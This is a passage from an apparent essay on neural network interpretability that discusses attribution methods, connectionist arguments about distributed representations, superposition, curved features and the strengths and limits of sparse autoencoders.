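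So a positive share doesn't imply that increasing the input will increase the output, and a share of zero doesn't imply that the model is insensitive to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made the second inference when it used Shapley values near zero to identify eligibility criteria that had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem concerns the worst case, which models trained in practice might avoid. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing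 on images. The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel and people rarely interpret saliency maps one pixel at a time.

Despite the theorem, attribution still works for linear models, and gradients still correctly describe very small changes. A user can also change the input many times and record what the model does. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a model with ten features whose output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90 percent of cases where a 5 percent change in a feature moves the output by more than 1 percent, with no false alarms.

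*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a newer theorem about ranking strongly correlated features. If several models fit the data about equally well but rely on different features, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, respond by giving up every axiom except linearity. They show that completeness, linearity and the requirement that irrelevant inputs get nothing together force every method to give nearly the same result as gradient times input when the model is close to linear. They instead define attributions for very simple functions and build up from there. One version gives each input the average output over all values of the other inputs. The impossibility theorem technically doesn't apply to this version, because it covers only complete methods. But the version still doesn't recover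 interactions. For both the AND and XOR formulas above, it gives every input one half.

### Attribution for language models

More recent work adds scores for combinations of inputs. For two inputs and a zero baseline, the Shapley-Taylor interaction index is

f(both on) − f(only the first on) − f(only the second on) + f(neither on)

which comes to +1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR. The three functions that single shares failed to separate now have different scores. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, extend the idea to any attribution method by measuring how the presence of one input changes another's share. Using Shapley values, an input to XOR has a share of 1 while the other is off, and switching the other on lowers this to 0. For AND the share rises from 0 to ½, and for OR it falls from 1 to ½.

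Language has many such cases. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" in *SPEX*. Methods that score one word at a time assigned positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", although neither word is positive alone. SPEX attributed the positive sentiment to the pair.

The obstacle is the number of combinations, since a text of 100 words has about 75 million combinations of five words. Earlier interaction methods handled up to about 20 inputs, while SPEX handles about 1,000. It masks many selections of words, records the model's output each time, and searches for a small set of combinations that accounts for the results. This works only if few combinations matter and each involves few words.

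For the models tested, that seems to be roughly true. When Kang and colleagues masked words at random, their scores predicted the output up to about 20 percent better than single-word methods did. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth as many runs of the model, because important large combinations usually contain important smaller ones. About 200 terms were enough for film reviews of 256 to 512 words. The models were small by present standards (the largest in the ProxySPEX tests had eight billion parameters), so it is unclear whether 200 terms would be enough for a current frontier model on a long task.

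This largely answers the XOR problem, but only partly answers the impossibility theorem. If a word can only be present or masked, there is no continuous neighbourhood, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. SPEX also runs the model thousands of times, which is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. But we can know what happens when a word is deleted without knowing what happens when it is replaced with another, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect their result to extend to inputs with more than a few possible values.

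More accurate decompositions can also be harder to understand. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) points out that including interactions of every size decomposes the output exactly. With 20 inputs, however, that decomposition has over a million terms, one for each possible set of inputs. It is equivalent to a table of the model's behaviour and no easier for a person to follow than the table.

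### A narrower question

Defenders of attribution can reply that these critics often expect too much of it. Butler and colleagues say their method answers the question "what combinations of inputs matter?", which they distinguish from how the model computes with those inputs. They regard the first question as preparation for the second. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly conceded in 2017 that they had not addressed interactions between inputs or the logic of the network.

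Attribution has been useful within those limits. Integrated gradients showed that a model for classifying questions treated the name "charles" as a sign that the answer would be yes or no. In a chemistry network, the method gave identical shares to atoms with different neighbours. This made the researchers suspect a problem, but they had to examine the network's architecture to find the flaw.

The reply is fair, but even the narrower question of which inputs mattered has no unique answer. The answer depends on the baseline and, as in the min(x₁, x₂) example, on the method.

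It also means that attribution says very little about whether a network divides into understandable parts. Here are two networks that compute XOR for inputs that are on or off:

first network: max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x)

second network: max(0, x + y) − 2 × max(0, x + y − 1)

In the first network, one neuron detects "x without y" and the other "y without x". In the second, one neuron counts the inputs that are on and the other detects when both are on. With both inputs on, the neurons have activations 0 and 0 in the first network, and 2 and 1 in the second. Yet in both networks the Shapley values are zero and the interaction is −2. A complete list of interactions would not distinguish the networks, but removing a neuron would. If the second neuron is removed from each, the first network outputs 0 when only y is on, while the second network still outputs 1.

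Sundararajan and colleagues required their method to give the same attributions to any two networks that produce the same output for every possible input, whatever their internal design. This requirement is sensible for assigning credit to inputs, but it excludes the information that reductionists and holists disagree about.

The failure of single shares on XOR therefore doesn't support holism, since each network can easily be explained in terms of two neurons. The success of SPEX suggests that a model's output on a given text often depends on a modest number of small word combinations, which is some evidence against the extreme case where everything depends on everything else. But it doesn't establish reductionism, because a network could produce such behaviour with parts that have no stable roles.

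Researchers can also apply the same mathematics inside a network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the players don't have to be inputs, and Neuron Shapley uses neurons or filters instead. Butler and colleagues scored attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, on a question-answering test. They could remove more heads when they accounted for interactions than when they scored each head separately. (Attribution graphs go further by tracing influence through internal parts.) A head's score measures how much the answer depends on that head, not what the head does, and equal scores for two neurons don't show whether they are related by AND or by OR. Before calculating any scores, researchers must also decide that heads or neurons are the right parts to score.

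## Does spreading a concept over many neurons make it indivisible?

Scoring neurons one at a time makes most sense if each neuron stands for one thing. In the 1980s the connectionists, who modelled the mind with networks of simple units, argued that a network often works better when its units don't each stand for one thing. Some philosophers went further and concluded that such a network has no separate part for any single belief. This was an early argument for something close to holism, and it was based on networks small enough to examine closely.

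### Patterns instead of places

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasted local and distributed representations. A local representation uses one unit for each thing. A distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units for each thing, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

An ordinary computer keeps each item at an address. A network with distributed representations stores an item by slightly changing many connections, so that it can later recreate the item's pattern of activity. When that pattern isn't active, it doesn't exist anywhere in the network. Every connection helps store many patterns, so no single place holds a particular memory.

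Spreading a concept over many neurons lets the network generalise without extra machinery. Suppose it learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its pattern for gorillas is similar to its pattern for chimpanzees, the same changes to the connections make it predict that gorillas like onions too.

Hinton and colleagues trained a network to connect 20 three-letter words with randomly chosen meanings, so no rule linked spelling to meaning. The network had 30 units for letters, 20 in the middle and 30 for features of meaning, and after training it was right 99.9 percent of the time. Removing any one of the middle units typically made errors slightly more common for several words instead of eliminating one word. They also added noise to the connections, which cut accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 percent, and then retrained the network on only some of the words. Its performance on the omitted words also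 improved substantially, although they had nothing in common with the retrained words except the weights that stored them.

After results like these it is tempting to say that each memory belongs to the network as a whole. But Hinton and colleagues also described a distributed network that anyone can understand unit by unit. Suppose one middle unit responds to every word that begins with CA, another to every word that ends in AT, and so on. Each active unit supports all the meaning features of all the words in its set, and a meaning feature turns on only if every active unit supports it. The features of CAT always have full support. A feature that belongs only to other words turns on by accident with probability

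[1 − (1 − p)^(w − 1)]^u

where p is the share of words that have the feature, w is the number of words in each set, and u is the number of active units. If p is 0.01 and w is 20, a single unit gives mistaken support about 17 percent of the time, but ten units all do so only about once in 40 million. Each unit is vague and the combination is precise. If p is 0.1, though, ten units make the mistake 23 percent of the time, so the scheme works only when each feature is rare.

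No unit in this design stands for a word, but each has a stable role that one phrase can describe. Neurons can therefore have individual roles even when a concept is spread over many of them.

### Do patterns have parts?

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to connectionism on different grounds. They said that connectionist and "classical" models both contain states that represent things, but only classical models are committed to symbols that combine as words do in a sentence. In a classical model, the thought that dogs have fur would contain one symbol for dogs and another for fur.

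The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that they had failed to appreciate distributed representations, which can have constituents of their own. In the simplest version, the pattern for a combination is the sum of the patterns for its components. If the pattern for an elephant is (1, 2, 0) and the pattern for a ball is (0, 1, 3), the pattern for the two together is (1, 3, 3). The sum still has two parts, even though all three neurons may help represent both objects.

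In Smolensky's best-known example, a network represents several scenes involving coffee, but no single pattern stands for coffee in all of them. A researcher could still describe a common core and the adjustments to it if the pattern changes slightly and predictably from scene to scene. But if it changes completely, there is no reason to say that the scenes share a part.

### A network with no place for a belief

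*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) applied these ideas to beliefs. Everyday explanations of behaviour rely on an assumption the paper calls propositional modularity, that a person can gain or lose a single belief, and that a belief can cause one action while playing no part in another. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau may know both that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train isn't running. Either belief could lead him to infer that the butler is lying, and it makes sense to ask which one did.

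They trained a network, which they called Network A, to judge whether 16 sentences were true, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. Network A also correctly judged "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training data.

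Every judgement the network makes draws on many of the same weights, biases and hidden units, and each of these helps to encode many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no distinct part of the network represents any one sentence. They therefore argued that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of "Dogs have fur" played a role in a particular judgement.

They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a classical model, someone could point to what had been added. But Networks A and B differed in many places, and the differences didn't correspond in any systematic way to the extra sentence. Both networks "know" that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues could find nothing common to both sets of weights that amounted to knowing it.

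They argued that if networks of this kind turned out to be the best models of human memory, then beliefs as we ordinarily think of them would not exist. They took no position on whether such models were right. The philosophical paper *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* disputes even the conditional claim, and notes that quantum physics doesn't describe tables and chairs either, yet nobody infers that tables and chairs don't exist. That dispute is about beliefs, but the relevant issue for explaining networks is whether a network with no separate part for each sentence must lack parts altogether.

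Some critics proposed that a belief might be the pattern of activity in the hidden units, such as (21, 75, 73, 12) for "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues answered that people hold beliefs for years without using them, while this pattern exists only when the network is processing that sentence. Other critics suggested that a belief might be the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that the dispositions for different sentences are functionally inseparable, so nobody can say that one was active and another was not.

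One objection compares the networks to a word processor, which may scatter a sentence over so many memory addresses that someone inspecting them would struggle to say where it was, but which can still erase that sentence and no other. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that their networks might contain a similar hidden encoding, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought critics should have to show that such an encoding was likely.

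### Two ways to have parts

Each of the 16 sentences is true if it pairs a mammal with a mammal's trait or a fish with a fish's trait. This simple rule suggests one way Network A could have parts without having separate beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues coded each sentence as 16 binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the trait. The third digit is 1 for fish and 0 for dogs and cats. Call it f. The trait half contains four or six 1s for fur, paws, fleas and legs, and two for scales, fins and gills. Call that count c. Two hidden neurons are then enough:

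mammal neuron = max(0, c − 2 − 4f)

fish neuron = max(0, 4f − c)

If the output is their sum, and any positive output means "true", this network judges all 16 sentences correctly. For "Dogs have fur" the neurons have activations 2 and 0, and for "Fish have legs" both are 0. The network also gets "Cats have legs", "Cats have scales" and even "Fish have eggs" right. (It would wrongly judge that dogs have eggs.)

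The argument about beliefs applies to this network too. It has no separate part for "Dogs have fur", and nobody could delete that judgement without affecting "Cats have paws". Yet two neurons with stable roles explain the network completely. Training may have produced something messier in Network A, but the lack of a separate part for each sentence doesn't show whether it did.

Rules don't help with arbitrary facts, such as the location of Henry's keys or the random word meanings. A network has to store these one by one, but it can store them in shared weights without making them inseparable. Suppose a network with two inputs and one output has the weights 2 and −1. It outputs 1 for the pattern (1, 1) and 3 for the pattern (1, −1), using both weights each time. But the weights are also the sum of (0.5, 0.5), which produces the first answer, and (1.5, −1.5), which produces the second.

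Subtracting the second pair leaves both weights at 0.5. The network still outputs 1 for the first pattern but now outputs 0 for the second, so like Henry it has lost one memory and kept the other. Before the subtraction, the second pair contributed 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 to the output for the first pattern, so it makes sense to say that the first memory was active and the second idle.

This is a very small example of the hidden encoding that Ramsey and colleagues conceded was possible. It works perfectly only because the two input patterns are at right angles, meaning that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives zero. If the patterns overlap, subtracting one memory disturbs the other. Hinton and colleagues observed that right-angled patterns prevent this interference but also remove the automatic generalisation that makes distributed representations attractive. A network that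 extends what it learns about chimpanzees to gorillas can't store the two sets of facts entirely separately. Separability is therefore a matter of degree, and some loss of it may be worth accepting for better generalisation.

### Directions instead of neurons

Researchers who study current networks usually answer the worry about distributed concepts by looking for directions. Suppose two features, a and b, determine the activations of two neurons:

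neuron 1 = a + b

neuron 2 = a − b

Both neurons respond to both features, but half the sum of their activations is exactly a, and half the difference is b. Ablating neuron 1 would corrupt both features, but removing the direction for a would leave the activations b and −b, from which the rest of the network could still recover b exactly.

Ablating neurons can therefore make a network look more holistic than it is. When Hinton and colleagues removed one unit, the network got slightly worse at several words, which showed that it did not store each word in its own unit. The same result could occur in a network that represents each word with a separate direction.

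A direction is useful as a part only if it keeps its meaning in different contexts, and Smolensky's representation of coffee changed with context. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) subtracted an image model's activations for a picture of a ball from its activations for a picture of a pink ball. Adding the difference to the activations for an elephant gave roughly the activations for a pink elephant, so "pink" was approximately the same direction for both objects.

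They also found that the activations for an elephant plus those for a pink ball came close to the activations for a picture containing both, and that photographs of a real dog and cat gave the same result. In ten further examples, addition worked significantly better than a baseline for the model's activations but not for the raw pixels. Adding two photographs pixel by pixel only blurs them together, so the additivity comes from the model.

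Klindt and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They argue that if hidden variables generate the data and a well-trained network preserves them all, the network must represent them linearly. The assumptions are strong and the experiments covered only a few objects, but the results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that each combination of concepts has its own unrelated pattern.

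### Five features in two dimensions

So far the number of features has been no larger than the number of neurons, but under the superposition hypothesis it can be larger. *Toy Models of Superposition* tested whether this can happen by training networks on artificial data, so that the researchers knew exactly what the features were. A typical network compressed a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tried to recover it:

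h = Wx

recovered x = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns swapped) measures how far h points along each direction, and b is a list of biases.

When most features were active at once, a network with five features and two dimensions represented the two most important features at right angles and did not represent the rest. When each feature was active only 5 percent of the time and all were equally important, the network represented all five, spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon. A network without the final max(0, ...) step never did this, because in a purely linear network interference always increases the loss by more than representing the extra features reduces it.

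Trigonometry shows how the pentagon works and when it fails. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1 and the biases are zero, the reading for a feature is the cosine of the angle between its direction and that of the active feature. If two features are active, their contributions add.

| Direction of feature | Reading if only 0° is active | Reading if 0° and 144° are active |
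|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.19 |
| 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 144° | 0 (from −0.81) | 0.19 |
| 216° | 0 (from −0.81) | 0 (from −0.5) |
| 288° | 0.31 | 0 (from −0.5) |

When only one feature is active, its reading is clearly the largest. The negative readings become zero, and only the two neighbours give false readings, of 0.31 each. A slightly negative bias can remove these too. The trained networks used such a bias, with slightly longer directions to compensate.

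When two features 144 degrees apart are active, the result is badly wrong. Each active feature reads as 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads as 0.62. A better reading method can't fix this, because the two active directions add up to the same two numbers the layer would hold if only the middle feature were active, at strength 0.62.

Such collisions are less common when features are sparser. If each feature is active 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on about 2 percent of inputs, compared with 81 percent if each is active half the time. Hinton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 1986 about units that each respond to a broad range of features. Such units can specify a feature very accurately, but only if the features present at one time are few and far apart.

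The networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* also reduced collisions by how they arranged features. Where possible, features that tended to occur together were at right angles, and interference was between features that rarely did. Making one of the five features much rarer than the others collapsed the pentagon into two pairs of opposite directions, and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

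Superposition lets a reductionist say that a small network is an imperfect imitation of a larger one in which each feature has its own neuron. On this view the parts are real but compressed. The toy experiments prove that networks can work this way. They don't show how much large models do, and the researchers said it was very unclear what would carry over. Arora and colleagues' 2026 results on neurons are another reason to treat this as an open question.

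### Superposition is not the same as polysemanticity

Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation for them. If a and b are features, the neurons a + b and a − b are both polysemantic, but they contain two features in two dimensions, so nothing is in superposition. Conversely, the residual stream of a transformer has no special set of neurons, so it makes little sense to call one of its entries polysemantic, but it can still hold more features than it has dimensions.

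A neuron may also seem polysemantic because the researcher is looking for the wrong features. A network can multiply x and y by calculating (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. Some of its neurons would track a single quantity, the sum x + y. A researcher who varied one input at a time would see these neurons respond when either x or y was large, and might conclude that they mixed two unrelated features.

The two cases need different remedies. If the features are out of line with the neurons, a change of basis separates them exactly. A basis is a set of directions that describes every activation pattern in exactly one way. It has only as many directions as the layer has dimensions, so no basis can give five features their own independent directions in a two-dimensional layer. When features outnumber dimensions, researchers need a larger dictionary of directions and an assumption that only a few are active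 at a time. Klindt and colleagues point to the theory of compressed sensing, which gives conditions under which sparse features can be recovered from fewer measurements than there are features. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do this in practice.

Superposition also complicates ablation, because removing exactly the right direction for one feature can still damage every other feature. In the pentagon, removing the 0° direction leaves the other four features on a single line, at positions 0.95, 0.59, −0.59 and −0.95. The features at 72° and 144° then differ only in strength.

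### Circles and curves

Some features don't fit a single direction. *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, gathers many examples. Citing Engels and colleagues (2024) and other studies, it reports that language models represent days of the week and months of the year as circles, and years in history as smooth curves.

A circle representing the days of the week isn't just two ordinary features, because its two coordinates mean little separately. If Monday is at 0 degrees and each following day is 360/7, or about 51, degrees further round, the cosine and sine of the angle give each day's position. Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine, 0.62, and differ only in their sines. The coordinates also constrain each other, since their squares must add up to 1. A network could add three days by rotating the point through about 154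 degrees.

A researcher could also describe the circle as seven separate directions, one for each day. On a plot, this would look much like the pentagon. But the pentagon's features can occur together and their order is arbitrary, whereas the days have a meaningful order and normally only one is represented at a time. Which description is better depends on whether later layers treat the days as separate items or use their order.

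Researchers at Goodfire trained a small model to predict the next image of a car in a valley, given the current state and a push to the left or right. The activations for different car positions lay along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two positions, the predicted image often became garbled, and sometimes the car jumped to an unrelated place. This can happen because the straight line leaves the curve. On the circle formed by the days of the week, for example, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, far from any day.

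This is good evidence that the model used the curve to represent position, because the researchers changed the representation and saw the expected effect. The model was tiny, though, and position is an obvious variable to look for. Goodfire's examples from language models are more varied, and it bases its claim that the evidence for curved structure is "undeniable" on the large number of studies it cites. Even if the evidence is that strong, it doesn't show that most features are curved, and Goodfire itself calls linear methods surprisingly powerful.

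Curved features are compatible with reductionism, though they are evidence against the view that every part of a network is a direction. Researchers can find and control the representation of the car's position, and it has a stable role. But they lose a standard way to search for parts, because they must discover each feature's shape as well as its location. Assuming the wrong shape can hide a feature's role. In a language model, Goodfire found a curve that arranges words by how closely they rhyme with "-ore", with "door" at one end and "wire" at the other. A sparse autoencoder broke this curve into 23 separate directions with labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'", and none of the labels mentioned rhyme.

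### What would be indivisible?

A change of basis fully separates features that have their own independent directions, however many neurons each one involves. Features in superposition can be separated approximately if few are active together. No change of basis breaks up a feature that forms a circle or curve, but the feature can be separated from the others and treated as one part whose value is a position along that shape.

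Crowded superposition is a harder case, because nobody can tell from the activations which features are active. Even so, the activations don't contain a hidden whole that only the network can use. If two combinations of features produce identical activations in a layer that all information must pass through, the later layers receive the same input either way, so the network's output can't depend on which combination was present.

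An indivisible code would give each combination of features its own arbitrary pattern of activations. Making a ball pink would change the activations in one way, making an elephant pink would change them in another, and neither change would help predict the effect of making a car pink. Describing the code would require listing every combination, since no basis, dictionary or curve could summarize it.

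Networks probably do not rely on such a code for most of what they do. Hinton and colleagues' account of generalisation requires similar things to have similar patterns, and an arbitrary code destroys that similarity. Network A worked out that cats have legs from what it had learned about dogs, which it could not have done with an arbitrary code. The argument is weaker for behaviour that a network has memorised, because similarity does not help there. It also allows for intermediate codes, as in Smolensky's coffee example, where a concept's pattern varies with its context but not at random. Researchers could look for these by repeating the subtraction for "pink" over hundreds of objects and measuring how much the result changes.

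## Can a second network find understandable parts in the first?

Separating features in superposition takes a large dictionary of directions, and nobody knows in advance which directions belong in it. Researchers look for them by training a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, on a large unlabeled sample of the first network's activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

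The encoder turns a layer's activations x into a long list of numbers, one for each entry in the dictionary:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights, the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and b and cᵢ are biases. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from whichever entries are above zero:

rebuilt x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1. Training adjusts all these weights and biases to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

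loss = |x − rebuilt x|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Without the penalty, a dictionary larger than the layer could rebuild the activations exactly in countless ways, most of them meaningless.

In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, the penalty favours rebuilding the activations from the feature that is actually active. Suppose only the feature at 0° is active, with strength 1. An autoencoder whose dictionary contains the five true directions could rebuild the activations from the 0° entry alone, with a penalty of 1λ. It could also rebuild them exactly from the two neighbouring entries, but each would need a strength of 1.62, for a total penalty of 3.24λ.

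When the features at 0° and 144° are active together, the penalty is 2λ for the two true entries but only 0.62λ for the inactive one between them, so it favours the wrong solution. An autoencoder therefore depends on such combinations being rare.

The penalty also makes every entry too small. If a feature has strength a, the loss (a − f)² + λf is lowest at f = a − λ/2. Many newer autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries for each token.

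A transcoder has the same sparse middle layer, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The entries in the transcoder's middle layer are therefore meant to capture steps in the computation, not just the contents of one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each entry can help predict the outputs of several MLP layers.

### Reading the dictionary

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on eight billion samples of activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The autoencoders learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries, and the researchers studied one with 4,096 entries most closely.

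One entry responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens that activated the entry and 98 percent of those that activated it strongly. The entry's direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons. The researchers found only one neuron with any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those examples was Arabic. Someone who studied the network neuron by neuron would probably have missed the feature.

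They also tested what the entry did. Subtracting it from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Fixing entries at a high value made the model write text that matched the entries' labels. These results are better evidence than the activating examples alone, because the autoencoder was trained only on the layer's activations, with no information about how the rest of the network used them.

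One of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which was which, to check that the team had not just picked good examples. He scored 412 samples, each covering a band of activation strengths, because a neuron can seem to respond to one thing when it is most active but respond to a mixture of things at lower levels. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable and 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. All the scores came from one member of the team, but the gap is large.

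Nobody can rate millions of entries by hand, so researchers usually show a language model some text that activates an entry, ask it for a label, and test whether the label predicts the entry's activity on new text. Bricken and colleagues also asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to judge from the label which tokens an entry would make more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

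In 2024 Anthropic researchers extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models at the time. This showed that the method could run on a large model. It was harder to establish whether the features were parts of the model itself.

### Good scores for an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of check on autoencoders that Adebayo and colleagues had run on saliency maps. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random ones. They then trained autoencoders on both the original and randomized models and had a language model label 100 entries from each autoencoder. To score a label, a language model read texts with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marks matched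 the label.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token got a new random list of numbers every time it appeared.

An entry from an untrained model shows how this can happen. It fired on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes. Such an entry is easy to label and to predict, but it reflects a word in the input and nothing that the network has learned. (The label it actually received also mentioned units of measurement and abbreviations, so the labelling is not very reliable either.)

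Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve sparse structure that is already in the text. If a list of sparse features z produces the activations x = Dz, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The features are the same and only their directions have changed, so an autoencoder can still find them. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser, and the researchers left open whether preserving sparsity or adding it matters more.

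Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check on their one-layer model by shuffling its weights. The shuffled model yielded many single-word entries and others they couldn't interpret, so training made a visible difference in that model. The two results are compatible because Heap and colleagues found a wider gap in small models than in large ones.

They also found that they could distinguish trained networks from random ones by measuring how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, and some entries covered many different words while still fitting their labels. In random models the entries stayed tied to one or a few tokens. So autoencoders do find something that the network acquired in training, but a high average score is not evidence that they have found it.

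### What the dictionary leaves out

An autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect, and the size of the error depends on how it is measured. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the reconstructed ones, they preserved 79 percent of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. Their largest dictionary preserved 94.5 percent.

These percentages compare the reconstruction with deleting the layer, which is a weak baseline. A stricter measure is how early in its training the original model performed equally well. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an autoencoder with 16 million entries for a single layer of GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023. With the rebuilt activations in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as it would have after 10 percent of its training. Small errors look large on this measure because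 models improve slowly late in training, but those late improvements are presumably much of what people want explained.

The missing part could be rare features that a larger dictionary would capture, or features that a single direction can't represent, such as circular ones. It could also be behaviour that has no stable parts, as a holist would expect. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities from the reconstruction error alone.

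### Splitting and absorption

The number of features depends on the size of the dictionary. In a dictionary with 512 entries, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 entries, they found three. One responded more to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled them until they noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Larger dictionaries had even more base64 entries, and one had over a hundred for the word "the" in different contexts.

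Bricken and colleagues conjectured that this feature splitting reveals real structure. In their view, the network has many similar features packed closely together, and a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one entry. The third base64 entry supports this view, because it reflects a real distinction that none of the researchers had been looking for. But a large enough dictionary could also reduce its loss by giving each training example its own entry, which would make it a list of examples rather than a set of parts. A split therefore reveals real structure only if the network treats the two cases differently.

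Feature absorption results more clearly from the penalty. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "elephant" with directions at right angles, and both are active with strength 1 whenever a text mentions an elephant. Using a separate entry for each incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single entry pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same activations with strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The autoencoder can therefore reduce the penalty by including the "animal" direction in the "elephant" entry and giving the "animal" entry a negative weight on the "elephant" direction, which keeps the "animal" entry at zero for elephants.

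In the example, the network's concept of animals has no exception, but anyone who read this dictionary would conclude that it has an odd one. Something similar may explain why the Arabic entry did not fire on the prefix "al-" in several texts where another Arabic entry did.

Keeping only the k largest entries doesn't remove the incentive, since using one entry instead of two frees one of the k places for another entry. The Matryoshka autoencoder, a design from 2025, addresses the problem by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones. Each small dictionary must rebuild the activations by itself. If "animal" is in the smallest dictionary and "elephant" isn't, the "animal" entry has to fire on elephants, because that dictionary has no other entry that covers them.

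### Autoencoders against simple probes

If a dictionary lists the concepts a network uses, its entries should help detect those concepts. Researchers usually compare them with a linear probe, a single direction fitted to human-labelled examples.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared autoencoders with probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds not in the training examples. The autoencoders did worse. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority.

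In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders in conditions where they expected a ready-made list of concepts to help, such as when labelled examples were few or labels were unreliable. The autoencoders did better than simpler methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods gave no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that promising early results misled them several times, and that these results disappeared once they found a stronger method to compare against.

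These results are stronger evidence against the dictionaries than against reductionism. A probe is also a direction in the activations, so its success suggests that information about harmful intent is available along one direction, which the dictionary either lacked or had split among several entries. Absorption could cause this, since an "animal" entry that does not activate on elephants is a poor detector of animals. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, and the network might not use it.

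Defenders can reply that the comparison leaves out the purpose of autoencoders, which is to discover features nobody has specified in advance. Fitting a probe requires already having the concept and labelled examples. No one would have fitted a probe for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Kantamneni and colleagues themselves say that autoencoders may be useful for other tasks. But discoveries are hard to evaluate, because nobody has a list of a real network's features to check them against.

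Researchers know the true features when they generate the data themselves. In 2026 *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four of the best current designs on such data. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. An autoencoder can evidently rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong parts. This weakens the case for newer designs whose main advantage is lower reconstruction error, which Kantamneni and colleagues had already warned may be a poor guide to usefulness. Synthetic data may be harder or easier to decompose than a real model's activations, so the percentages don't apply directly to real models.

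### Dividing the weights

A dictionary of activations lists what a layer represents, but the network's computation is in its weights. Parameter decomposition splits the weights instead of the activations. The memory example in the previous section was a decomposition of this kind done by hand, with the weights 2 and −1 split into one pair for each stored answer, (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −1.5).

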